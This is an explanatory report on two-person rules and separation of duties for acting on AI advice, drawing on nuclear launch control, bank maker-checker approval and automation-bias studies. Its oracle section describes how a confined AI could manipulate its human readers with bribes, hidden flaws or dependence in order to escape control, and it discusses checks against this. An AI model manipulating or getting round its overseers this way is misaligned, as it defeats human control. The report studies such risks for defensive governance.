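# Two-person rules and separation of duties for acting on AI advice

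## What a two-person rule is and why AI advice raises the question

Under a two-person rule, an act can go ahead only if at least two authorised people take part in it or consent to it. A shop safe with two locks works this way if two employees each carry one key, since neither can open it alone. Nuclear forces apply the rule to weapons, and banks apply it to payments. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance now want it for decisions people make with AI's help.

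The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* as the continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people. Each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task, and each must know the security requirements. NIST took this definition from a Defense Department instruction. A colleague who turns a key when asked, without understanding the work, does not meet this standard.

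Separation of duties is the wider idea of dividing a process so that no one person controls all the steps needed to complete it. NIST's glossary entry for *SoD* gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. An organisation can enforce the division statically, by defining roles that the same person may never hold together, or dynamically, by checking when someone asks for access. NIST classes the two-person rule as dynamic. Any authorised user may act first, and any other authorised user may act second. A computer can easily enforce this by comparing two login names, but it cannot check whether the second user has formed their own judgement.

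Banks often use a form of separation of duties called maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and another must approve it before it takes effect. In a small firm, the bookkeeper might enter a transfer to a supplier and the owner might approve it. Citi offers this to commercial customers as "dual approval" and lets each firm choose its approvers and their limits. In this report, an approver is a person who must consent before an action can go ahead.

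AI advice is AI output that has an effect only if people read it and act on it. If a bookkeeper asks an AI tool whether an invoice looks genuine, the answer is advice, and no money moves until somebody pays. A tool that could send the payment itself would be acting, and a firm might want two people to approve the payment then too, but that would be a different problem.

### Three things a second person might stop

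Suppose the firm pays nobody unless the bookkeeper and the owner both agree. This rule might protect it from a disloyal insider, an honest mistake, or a bad recommendation that both of them receive. It protects much better against some of these than others.

Security standards use two-person rules chiefly to guard against disloyal insiders, such as a bookkeeper who invents a supplier and pays herself. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, recommends dual authorisation to reduce this risk. It also advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to make collusion less likely, and to weigh the risk of waiting for a second person when someone must respond at once. The catalogue's entry on separation of duties, available in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, similarly aims to make abuse difficult for anyone without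 an accomplice. It adds that the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audits. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives the reasoning most directly: two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. It offers no figures, but the principle is hard to dispute as long as the two people have different interests.

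The bookkeeper may make an honest mistake, such as adding a zero to the amount or picking the wrong supplier from a list. Citi gives this as a main reason for dual approval, saying that everybody makes a mistake eventually, however clever or well trained they are. The second person can catch the mistake because they can compare the payment with the invoice and see, for example, that the invoice is for 1,000 but the screen shows 10,000.

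Now suppose that a fraudster sends the firm a forged invoice with a new account number. The AI tool compares it with earlier invoices, misses the change and recommends payment. The bookkeeper reads the recommendation and enters the transfer correctly. The owner reads the same recommendation, sees that the transfer agrees with it, and approves. Nobody has stolen anything or mistyped anything, and the money is gone. This is a false approval, meaning consent to an act that should have been refused. (The opposite error, a false refusal, would be turning away a genuine supplier.)

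The second person failed to catch the error here because both approvers relied on a shared source, meaning one system, display or record on which all approvers base their judgement. The owner's loyalty did not help, since the bookkeeper was loyal too. Comparing the payment with the recommendation did not help either, since the recommendation itself was wrong. Under the NIST definition, the two people watch for incorrect or unauthorised *procedures*, and a mistaken instruction breaks no procedure if it arrives through the proper channel and both people carry it out properly. The best-known example is launch crews, who check that an order is authentic, not that it is wise.

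With AI advice, the concern is that the recommendation itself may be bad. Firms that use AI still face dishonest and careless staff, but the older rules deal with them whether or not AI is involved.

### Readers of an oracle

The question also arises in AI safety research. Some researchers wanted to use a machine far more capable than any person while keeping it confined, so they proposed one that only answers questions, which they call an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes it as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. A longer companion paper, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, covers methods of controlling an oracle more fully. As long as the confinement holds, an oracle can affect the world only through the people who question it and read its answers.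 The number of those people, and their independence from each other, might therefore limit the harm it can do.

The companion paper treats these people as the weak point. An oracle could offer a reader riches, or a world without disease, in return for its freedom. It could supply brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. Or people could depend on it so much that they would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

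A second reader helps with only some of these risks. One is useful against a bribe for the same reason as against a crooked bookkeeper, because the oracle has to win over two people, though it may well try to persuade them both. A second reader adds very little against the flawed technology if both readers study the same blueprint with the same knowledge, because the flaw is equally hard for both to see. Dependence is probably the worst case for a two-person rule, since it would affect the whole organisation, including both approvers.

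On this account, choosing an incorruptible gatekeeper is not enough, and the companion paper adds further checks. One is to limit the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to manipulate its readers, although the answers could still steer them. Another is to test a random sample of answers. People would ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time, and would then work through perhaps a thousand of the answers exhaustively. They would pick the sample after the oracle had answered, so that it could not behave well only on the tested questions. This gives a fair estimate of how trustworthy the oracle is overall, but it is less help to an approver who must decide today on one unverified answer.

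Another proposal is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then work only if they all happened to tell the same one, which is unlikely if the oracles and their motives differ enough. Two people who read a single oracle's answer lack this protection, because the same lie reaches them both. Even so, the paper concludes that checks of this kind are probably too uncertain to rely on.

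### Proposals to require a second approver for AI

The oracle papers describe a machine that did not exist when they appeared, but more recent proposals cover systems that organisations already use. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), a governance framework, requires dual control for high-impact actions, meaning that several qualified people must approve any action above a set level of risk. The system must also show its reviewers the inputs it used, a trace of its reasoning and the alternatives. All the reviewers therefore rely on material supplied by the system they are checking. This requirement is also in tension with the advice to keep an oracle's answers short. A full explanation gives reviewers more to check than a bare "yes", but it also gives the machine more room to mislead them.

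*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty older mechanisms that societies have used to make sure somebody can object or check, from the football referee to the devil's advocate. The sixteenth is "two keys", which two officers must turn at the same moment and which are too far apart for one person to reach both. The paper applies this mechanism to systems that act faster than people can respond. It argues that the decision to let such a system run gives away control and cannot be undone, so two people should make it together beforehand, or nobody should make it.

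Two other entries in the list bear more closely on advice. "Four eyes" is the banker's rule that whoever enters a payment cannot approve it, and the reason given is that nobody sees their own mistake. "One witness is no witness" comes from Deuteronomy and Roman law, and the entry applies it to machines by saying that one model that checks another still counts as a single witness. The same reasoning seems to extend to two people who both take their view of a case from one model, since their two signatures in effect represent one witness.

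The list is good evidence that the idea is old and widespread, but it does not show that the idea works for AI advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues call their examples illustrative analogies and say they are not evidence that arrangements from other fields will transfer to AI. They also point out where the analogies fail: societies built the older mechanisms for slower things that could not read the check and plan around it. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

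### Automation bias

None of this would matter much if both approvers always looked into a case for themselves. The owner could telephone the supplier, for example, and learn that the invoice was forged. But people who have an automated aid tend to look less. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such an aid instead of checking other available information. Researchers first described it in aviation, well before the current generation of AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

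The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid missed it. For example, the tool gives no warning about the changed account number, so the bookkeeper does not check it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid when it is wrong. The tool flags a genuine invoice as fraudulent, and the owner refuses to pay for goods she ordered herself. Wrong advice to pay can also lead to a commission error if the approver follows it despite contrary evidence in the file.

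*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warned of dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than those who had no such software, presumably because they took the lack of an alert to mean the prescription was safe. Participants also acted on false alerts.

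Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the remaining forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures to practice because the experimenters simulated the AI, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. If a hospital asked a second inexperienced radiologist to confirm the first one's rating, and both saw the same wrong suggestion, the second check would help far less than their normal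 accuracy suggests.

Some evidence suggests that the bias extends to the use of language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed the bias when making diagnoses with a state-of-the-art model. It is not known whether such models make the bias worse. Their fluent, assured prose could well inspire more confidence than it deserves, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

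Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. A two-person rule replaces that user with two people who must both approve acting on the AI's advice. Whether this makes acting on the advice safer depends partly on what kind of independence the approvers need. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA's practice of having the software on which astronauts' lives depend checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget. Two approvers could be separated in all these ways and still read the same recommendation on the same screen. The rule's value also depends on whether the approvers' independence, of whatever kind, survives once both trust the same AI.

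## How nuclear two-person control works

Two-person control of nuclear weapons starts long before launch. Mechanics, couriers, guards and aircrew work under what the US Air Force calls the two-person concept. According to the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, the aim is that no lone individual should have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset.

The best-known statement of the Air Force version is Air Force Instruction 91-104, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control together.) The instruction's stated purpose was to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" involving a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. In March 2020 the Air Force replaced it with a broader instruction,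 91-101, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in April 2022. A supplement for units in Europe and Africa, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), was still based on the 2020 edition when it was revised in March 2024.

The newer instruction gives two-person control a more modest purpose, to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something wrong. This is probably more realistic, since the second person may miss the act or be complicit in it.

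### Two people who can catch each other

A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorised people must be present during any operation or task. The U.S. Air Force counts it as a violation if one person alone in the zone had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened, and anyone who notices must report it. But one member of a group of three may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of the others' sight, as long as the lavatory gives no access to the weapon and the other two know where their colleague is and why. A war exercise does not justify departing from the rule, though an emergency that threatens people or the weapon can.

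Each member of the team must be present and, as under the NIST definition, understand the task well enough to detect an incorrect act. The Air Force also requires training in surety, and a member who sees an incorrect act must step in at once to stop it. If an electrician who is not qualified as a team member has to enter the zone, a full two-person team must escort them and understand enough of the work to spot an error in it.

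The second person can recognize a mistake partly because the Air Force requires staff to perform nuclear surety procedures exactly as written. That person can compare each step with the text. A business owner who wonders whether an AI tool is right about an invoice has no such text. She can use a checklist to decide which checks to make, but she can't tell from it whether the supplier is genuine.

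Everyone on a team must also pass a screening programme. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies it to people who control or handle nuclear weapons, control access to them, or have access to the sealed authenticators that crews use to check a launch order. Commanders certify these people at the start and monitor them throughout the assignment. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), commanders look for behaviour that shows integrity, reliability, trustworthiness, allegiance and loyalty. Two people who hold only an interim certificate may not form a team.

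Screening lowers the chance that either person is disloyal, and pairing limits what a disloyal person can do if screening fails. But the same programme vets both partners, so a weakness in it could let through two disloyal people as easily as one.

### Keys, locks and codes

Equipment enforces part of the rule. The Titan II, a Cold War missile, had the well-known pair of widely spaced keys, according to Eric Schlosser's account, which the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes in *Two-man rule* (2018). The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) requires designs that prevent any single operator from transmitting the authorisation and launch command signal. Aircraft with several crew members need separate consent controls, far enough apart that different people must operate them.

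Keys alone would not stop two officers who had agreed to start a war, so the weapon system must not contain enough information to generate a launch before a launch order arrives in an Emergency Action Message. Similarly, under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), no individual, code courier team or code installation team may hold at one time a combination of codes that reveals everything needed to enable or launch a weapon.

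The Air Force also relies on crews in other bunkers to stop two people who collude. At least two launch control centres in a squadron normally monitor each missile, and each can block a launch. If a single centre sends a launch command, a timer must give the others at least 30 minutes to notice and stop it. Their crews must begin blocking the launch immediately if they see signs of an unauthorised command.

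### Who may not join a team

Some people are unsuitable for two-person teams because of what they know. The Department of Energy uses the label Sigma 14 for sensitive information about how someone might deliberately cause an unauthorised nuclear detonation, including ways to bypass the safeguards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (Directive 3150.02, 2013) barred anyone with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams that might give access to a nuclear weapon. The department cancelled the directive in December 2024, but its replacement, the instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), keeps this restriction.

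The likely reason is that a partner can stop only what they can recognise. If one technician knows a way around a safeguard and the other has never heard of it, the second could watch every movement and still miss the dangerous one. Removing the expert from the team keeps its two members roughly equal in what they could do and what they could detect.

Other exclusions depend on a person's role. The guard who controls entry to a no-lone zone cannot count as the second member of a team inside it. People who store and account for tamper-evident seals cannot install them, since someone who did both could break a seal and secretly replace it.

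These rules make it hard for either partner to act without the other noticing, but they do little to make the partners think differently. Both have had similar training, passed the same screening and learned the same procedures. This helps in maintenance work, because the Air Force wants them to agree on what a correct step looks like, but it helps less if the procedure itself is wrong.

### From the President to the crew

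The President is the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons, according to Department of Defense policy. Much of what follows a President's decision is secret, but the outline is public. The President may confer with advisers and then chooses from prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase. To confirm their identity, the President reads a code from a personal card to an officer at a military command centre. The centre then sends the order to the forces as a short coded message.

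In a Minuteman launch control centre, two officers receive the launch order, and the U.S. Air Force requires both to authenticate it before they start to enable or launch a missile. One of them may sleep during much of a normal shift, but both must be awake once the authenticators are out of their locked container. A commander may depart from many safety rules in an emergency, but nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order.

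The officer at the command centre has checked that the order came from the President, and the crew has checked that the message came through the proper channel. Neither check covers whether the attack is wise, and the crew has no way to judge that because it cannot see the intelligence, the state of diplomacy or the warning data. Similarly, under the U.S. Air Force's design rules for the equipment, targeting data that arrive through national command channels count as valid on receipt.

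In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. His question was reasonable, but he could not have found out by following any procedure in the launch capsule, because an authentic order can come from a President who is deluded, misinformed or mistaken.

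The Air Force leaves judgement out of the crew's job because of what its doctrine calls a "usability paradox": nuclear weapons must be usable enough to convince an enemy that the United States could employ them quickly, but not so usable that one person or a mechanical fault could set them off. If crews could refuse an order on its merits, an enemy might doubt that orders would be carried out, and junior officers could veto an elected President's decision. Officers do have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but legality is a narrower question, and a short coded message gives a crew little information to judge it.

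People who worry about a bad launch order have therefore looked for a second person higher in the chain of command. In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the Secretary of Defense certify that an order is valid and the Attorney General certify that it is legal. These officials would have far more information than a launch crew, but they would formally certify only the order's validity and legality. The President would still decide whether it was wise.

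Copying the launch crew's procedure for AI advice would give the second person the wrong job, because both people would authenticate the advice and neither would check its content. Suppose the bookkeeper and the owner each confirm that a recommendation to pay an invoice came from the firm's approved AI tool and that nobody altered it on the way. They have ruled out a forged recommendation, but if the tool misread the invoice, their checks would not catch the mistake.

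The firm is in some ways worse off than the launch crew. A launch order comes from a person who has the authority to decide and can consult advisers. The tool's recommendation may have no such person behind it. The two approvers may be the first people to consider the payment, so if they only check that the recommendation is authentic, nobody will have decided whether the payment should be made.

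### The 2007 flight from Minot to Barksdale

A check that people are able to make can still fail because they skip it. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles were due for retirement and should have carried no nuclear warheads, but six of them did.

The missiles hung in two groups of six, and the nuclear warheads were all in one group. The crew that took the missiles out of storage did not properly check the warheads. Others moved the missiles to a B-52 bomber and loaded them without discovering the mistake. Before take-off, a flight officer inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the group without nuclear warheads. The aircraft stood at Minot overnight and flew to Barksdale the next day. Nobody knew that the missiles needed the protection given to nuclear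 weapons until a ground crew at Barksdale noticed the warheads that evening, about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage.

The Air Force's investigation blamed a decline in adherence to weapons-handling standards at the two bases. A Defense Science Board task force, led by the retired general Larry Welch, reported in 2008 and saw a wider loss of attention to the nuclear mission. These findings establish that several people skipped their checks or did them inadequately. The most natural explanation is that each person trusted the people before them, though the findings do not prove what anyone was thinking. A loader who receives a missile from the storage crew has some reason to think the crew inspected it.

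The case also exposes a gap in any rule that applies only to dangerous items. Once the missiles had left storage, everyone thought they were ordinary ones, so nobody thought the two-person concept applied. Adding people to the loading crew would not have helped much if they all shared this belief. A firm could make the same mistake with AI advice by requiring a second approver only for payments that the AI tool marks as risky. If the tool failed to detect a forged invoice, the second approver would never see it.

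Sometimes the second person is on duty but provides no check. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* relays an Associated Press report from October 2013 about two launch crews, one at Minot and one at Malmstrom in Montana. Each deliberately left the blast door of its control centre open while one of the two officers slept. The rules let one officer sleep, but only with the door closed. Both centres had the required two officers on duty, so a roster would not have shown the violation.

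### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, and he described three ways this could happen.

Sagan calls the first a common-mode error, where an added safeguard introduces a fault that can defeat the whole system. For example, a guard might be a thief or a terrorist sympathiser. Suppose each guard independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is then about 1% with 10 guards and nearly 5% with 50. If one disloyal guard can open the gate alone, adding the 40 guards increases this particular danger.

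A two-person rule is a good reply to this form of the argument because nobody can open the gate alone. But it works only if whatever corrupts one key-holder is unlikely to affect the other, and robbers have managed to coerce both. Robert Pedersen of Sandia National Laboratories describes two cases in *Two-Person Control* (2017). In 1983 an employee at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow told a gang which two guards held the vault's keys and combinations. The gang poured a flammable liquid over both guards, and they gave in. In 2004 another gang took hostages from the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, and the officials then let the robbers into the bank to take £26.5 million. Neither pair of key-holders had conspired, but one threat reached both people, much as one bad recommendation can reach two approvers.

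The second route is social shirking. People may take less care if they believe somebody else is also on guard, an effect that experiments on social loafing examine. The Minot incident looks like an example, although poor training and slack discipline could also have produced the same result. The Air Force tries to prevent shirking by giving both people the same full duty. Both launch officers must authenticate the order, so neither can properly leave it to the other.

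The third is overcompensation, in which people feel safer and so take more risk. For example, a firm might let staff act on AI advice for payments up to 10,000, then add a second approver and raise the limit to 100,000. If the second approver reads the same recommendation and almost always agrees, the possible loss on each payment has grown tenfold with very little added protection. The firm could avoid this by keeping the original limit until it had evidence that the second approver catches errors.

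Martin Landau's earlier paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), is more favourable to redundancy. It argues that overlapping parts can make an organisation more reliable than any single part, provided that they fail independently. Sagan in effect replies that people in an organisation often don't fail independently, because they share managers, habits and assumptions and, unlike backup generators, know about each other.

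The United States has had no known unauthorised nuclear launch. This is some evidence that the whole system works, but weak evidence that the second person in particular makes a difference. Codes, locks, screening and monitoring from other centres protect the same weapons, and such a launch might have been very unlikely even without the two-person concept.

Barksdale is a better counterexample to the idea that extra checks merely invite neglect. The ground crew there came after many others who had handled the missiles, and had as much reason as anyone to assume that someone had already checked them. But they found the warheads because they looked at the missiles themselves.

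## How maker-checker approval works in finance

Accountants traditionally divide the handling of money and goods into three duties: authorising a transaction, recording it, and holding the asset. A storekeeper who steals a laptop can't delete it from the stock records, so the next count will show it missing. A bookkeeper can delete the record but has no key to the storeroom. A manager could sign a false order to scrap the laptop, but someone else would have to hand it over. Many firms also have someone check the records by counting the stock or comparing the ledger with the bank statement.

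Dividing the work can catch honest mistakes too. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published an influential paper on how commercial computer security differs from military security. Three years later, Nash and Poland discussed its explanation of why firms separate duties in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*. The aim is to keep a firm's records consistent with what actually happened. Software usually can't directly verify that twenty boxes reached the warehouse, so the firm splits the work among different people. If the clerk enters twenty boxes and the storekeeper counted eighteen, the figures won't match and somebody can investigate. But this works only if the storekeeper counted the boxes himself instead of copying the clerk's figure.

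Clark and Wilson's other main safeguard was the "well-formed transaction", which lets staff change records only through set procedures that keep the books consistent, such as matching every debit with a credit. Books can balance and still record a delivery that never happened, so a firm also needs separation of duties.

### One payment from entry to release

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 1,000. The bookkeeper (the maker) enters the supplier's name, account number and amount, and the software stores the payment as pending. In a larger firm, a purchasing officer then verifies that the goods arrived and the price is as agreed. The owner (the checker) opens the pending payment, compares it with the paperwork and either approves it or sends it back. The software releases the instruction to the bank only after approval.

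The owner's approval has to apply to the payment that goes out. If the bookkeeper could change the account number afterwards, the approval would be worthless. Nash and Poland propose attaching a label to each invoice that records who carried out each step. When someone changes the data, the software clears the names beside any steps that the change invalidates, and people must do those steps again. The software also uses the label to enforce the order of the steps, so nobody can authorise a payment before somebody has verified the invoice.

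Nash and Poland also describe the Racal-Guardata RGL250, a sealed hand-held device that banks used to protect payment instructions sent by telex, fax or telephone. Several thousand were in use by 1990. A clerk typed in the instruction, and two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, confirmed the details on the screen. The device then produced an eight-digit code, which the recipient used to confirm who had sent the instruction and that nobody had altered it. The clerk did not have to log in, because the banks held the officers responsible for the accuracy of the clerk's work.

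This is a strong defence against a dishonest officer or an altered message, but an authentic instruction, like an authentic launch order, can still be wrong. The two officers also depended on the same screen being accurate. Thieves exploited a similar dependence at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

### Fixed roles and the same-transaction rule

In the static form of separation, each person has a fixed role. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, supervisors authorise payment, and nobody does another group's job. This is easy to enforce because an administrator can check for conflicts once, when assigning the roles.

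Nash and Poland argue that most firms don't work this way. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But firms do prohibit an officer from verifying an invoice she entered herself. Nash and Poland therefore propose a looser rule, under which a person may perform a step if they have authority for that type of step and have not performed any other step on the same item. A clerk still cannot authorise payments, because clerks lack the authority.

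To apply the looser rule, software must track individuals as well as roles. If it checked only that an officer entered the invoice and an officer verified it, the same officer could do both.

Fixed roles cause trouble when somebody is away, and the looser rule can too. Suppose the only supervisor in the office at lunchtime has already verified an invoice that needs authorising at once. Nash and Poland warn that if the rules make everyone wait, staff will break them by borrowing passwords. Their solution is to let another person who is authorised to verify invoices redo the verification and take over responsibility for it, which frees the supervisor to authorise the payment. This is practical, but it relies on the new person checking the invoice. If he merely adds his name as a favour, the supervisor has in effect done both steps alone.

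The looser rule also makes it easier to trade favours. If two officers can each enter and verify invoices, they can approve each other's false ones, and no invoice will show the same name twice. With fixed roles, a dishonest clerk can't return a verifier's favour in this way.

Neither version works well if the firm looks at only one computer system. In control AC-5, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, NIST says that violations of separation of duties can span systems and applications, so an organisation should consider all of them together. For example, an employee might be able to create suppliers in the purchasing system and approve payments in the banking system. Duties could look properly divided within each system, yet the employee could invent a supplier and pay it.

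Checking the names on an approval also doesn't show whether those people are competent. For changes to important computer systems, NIST's dual-authorisation control in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires both people to be skilled enough to tell whether a proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved. The equivalent in a bank would be a checker who understands what the payment software will do with the entries on the screen.

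### Why a thief needs an accomplice

In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave a general argument for requiring two keys. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can defeat the lock. They called this principle separation of privilege and gave bank safe-deposit boxes as one example.

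The argument is most convincing for a breach of trust. A bookkeeper who can pay herself needs only the willingness to steal. If the owner must approve the payment, she has to deceive or recruit him. Recruiting a colleague is dangerous because she has to reveal the plan before she knows whether he will agree. He becomes a witness if he refuses, and if he agrees she has to share the money and rely on his silence for years. Many people who would steal alone would presumably give up, even if a colleague would have agreed to help.

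The argument is weaker for deception, since one forged invoice can fool both key-holders and the forger needs no accomplice in the firm.

### Do two officials take fewer bribes than one?

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no earlier theoretical analysis or solid evidence that it reduced corruption, and tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

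One participant played a briber and could send an official up to 12 units of money, each worth five euro cents. The experimenter tripled whatever the briber sent. An official who rejected the bribe kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public was either four other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. A purely selfish official would take the bribe and skip the favour, so a briber who expected this would send nothing. A corrupt deal therefore needed trust, which the same players could build over ten rounds.

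In some sessions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and any remaining disagreement counted as a refusal. Because either official could stop a deal, two officials deciding independently should have completed no more deals than a single official.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% of the time with two who each received the full tripled bribe. When the two officials had to split the bribe, deals succeeded 42% of the time, even though bribers sent more on average. Pairs were especially likely to do the favour after a large bribe. Schikora's explanation is that two people were better at working out that favours would keep the bribes coming, and that in their discussions, arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public.

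The 25% figure overstates how honest lone officials were, because a deal also counted as a failure when an official took the bribe and did nothing in return. But this does not explain the whole result, since the average harm to outsiders also rose, from about €3 to more than €5.

A more serious problem with applying the result to a bank is that the experiment removed most of the difficulty of recruiting an accomplice. The briber's money reached both officials automatically. Neither had to approach the other with a criminal proposal, and neither could report the other to the police. The game's fixed cost for doing the favour could represent the risk of punishment, but it is a poor substitute for the fear that a colleague will talk. The experiment is better evidence about two people who already share a temptation and can discuss it than about a lone thief looking for help.

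Other experiments give mixed results. Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering or taking bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups. The participants were students at universities in Kassel and Nankai, 504 in all according to Li, Bühren and Frank (2015), in *Converted data*. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that adding a second person on the briber's side had no effect in a single round but lowered bribes when the game was repeated. Adding a second official has also reduced corruption in the laboratory by making bribers less certain of success, though the benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would accept.

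Laboratory games may exaggerate how readily people cheat together. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, found more joint dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. It also found more when financial incentives were high, which is a concern for banks. Together, the experiments don't justify abandoning second approvers, but they do undermine the assumption that a veto is enough, because the person who holds it may not want to use it.

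### Rotation and compulsory leave

Firms try to prevent collusion by changing who works with whom. The officials in Schikora's experiment stayed together for ten rounds, so each could expect to profit from the other's cooperation later. Two employees who share a desk for ten years are in a similar position. If the firm assigns a different checker every week, a dishonest maker has to recruit several checkers or wait for an accomplice's turn to come round again.

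The RGL250 had a simple form of this built in. Each morning a manager activated one or two officers from each of two teams, and every instruction needed an officer from both. Two corrupt officers on the same team could never approve a payment by themselves, and two on different teams could do so only on days when both were active. The protection was limited because the device recognised no more than twelve officers, and a branch might have had fewer.

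Compulsory leave works mainly by exposing fraud that is already under way. Many banks require people in sensitive jobs to take an unbroken break, often two weeks, while someone else does their work. Suppose a clerk steals a payment from customer A. To hide the theft, he credits A with money from customer B, then covers B's account with money from customer C. He has to keep doing this to avoid discovery. If he is away and cannot log in, a customer may soon complain that a bill they paid is showing as unpaid, and the replacement will find out why.

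Both measures depend on the replacement being honest and seeing the work afresh. They help much less with an error the replacement shares, such as one from the firm's AI tool.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank made one of the largest mistaken payments in banking history. Three people had approved it, and nobody was trying to steal anything.

The cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016, and Citibank, as agent, passed its payments on to the lenders. According to Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022), a summary of the later appeal, the bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. The principal was not due until 2023.

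Citibank handled the loan with a program called Flexcube. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that staff could complete the restructuring only by entering it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank. To pay out less than $8 million, staff therefore had to enter an instruction to pay hundreds of millions, and only the correct settings would keep most of that money in the bank.

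According to the federal trial court in New York, Citibank required a maker to enter the transaction, a checker to review it and a more senior approver to give final consent. All three people believed that setting one field to the wash account would keep the principal in the bank, but the manual required them to set three fields. The maker set only one, the checker saw the setting he expected, and the approver accepted it too.

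The emails between them did not help, because they passed the maker's description up the chain. The approver read that the principal was going to the wash account, which the maker intended and believed, but the software was not about to send it there. Anyone who shared the maker's belief about the one completed field would have found that it matched the description.

Flexcube displayed a last warning that money would leave the bank, without giving the amount. The staff expected money to leave because they were paying interest. The warning would also have been appropriate for the correct payment, so it gave them no reason to suspect an error, and the bank sent out about $894 million.

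Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. It recovered about $385 million, but some lenders refused to return the rest. In 2021 the trial court ruled that they could keep it, which would have cost the bank about $500 million. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022. The appeal was about who was entitled to the money, so the reversal does not affect the account of how the three approvals failed.

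Three different people took part in the Citibank payment, so it satisfied both a fixed-role rule and the rule against one person doing two steps on the same transaction. Rotation would probably have helped only if it had brought in someone who knew about the other two fields. The weakness was that all three people shared a false belief and nothing in the approval process made any of them test it.

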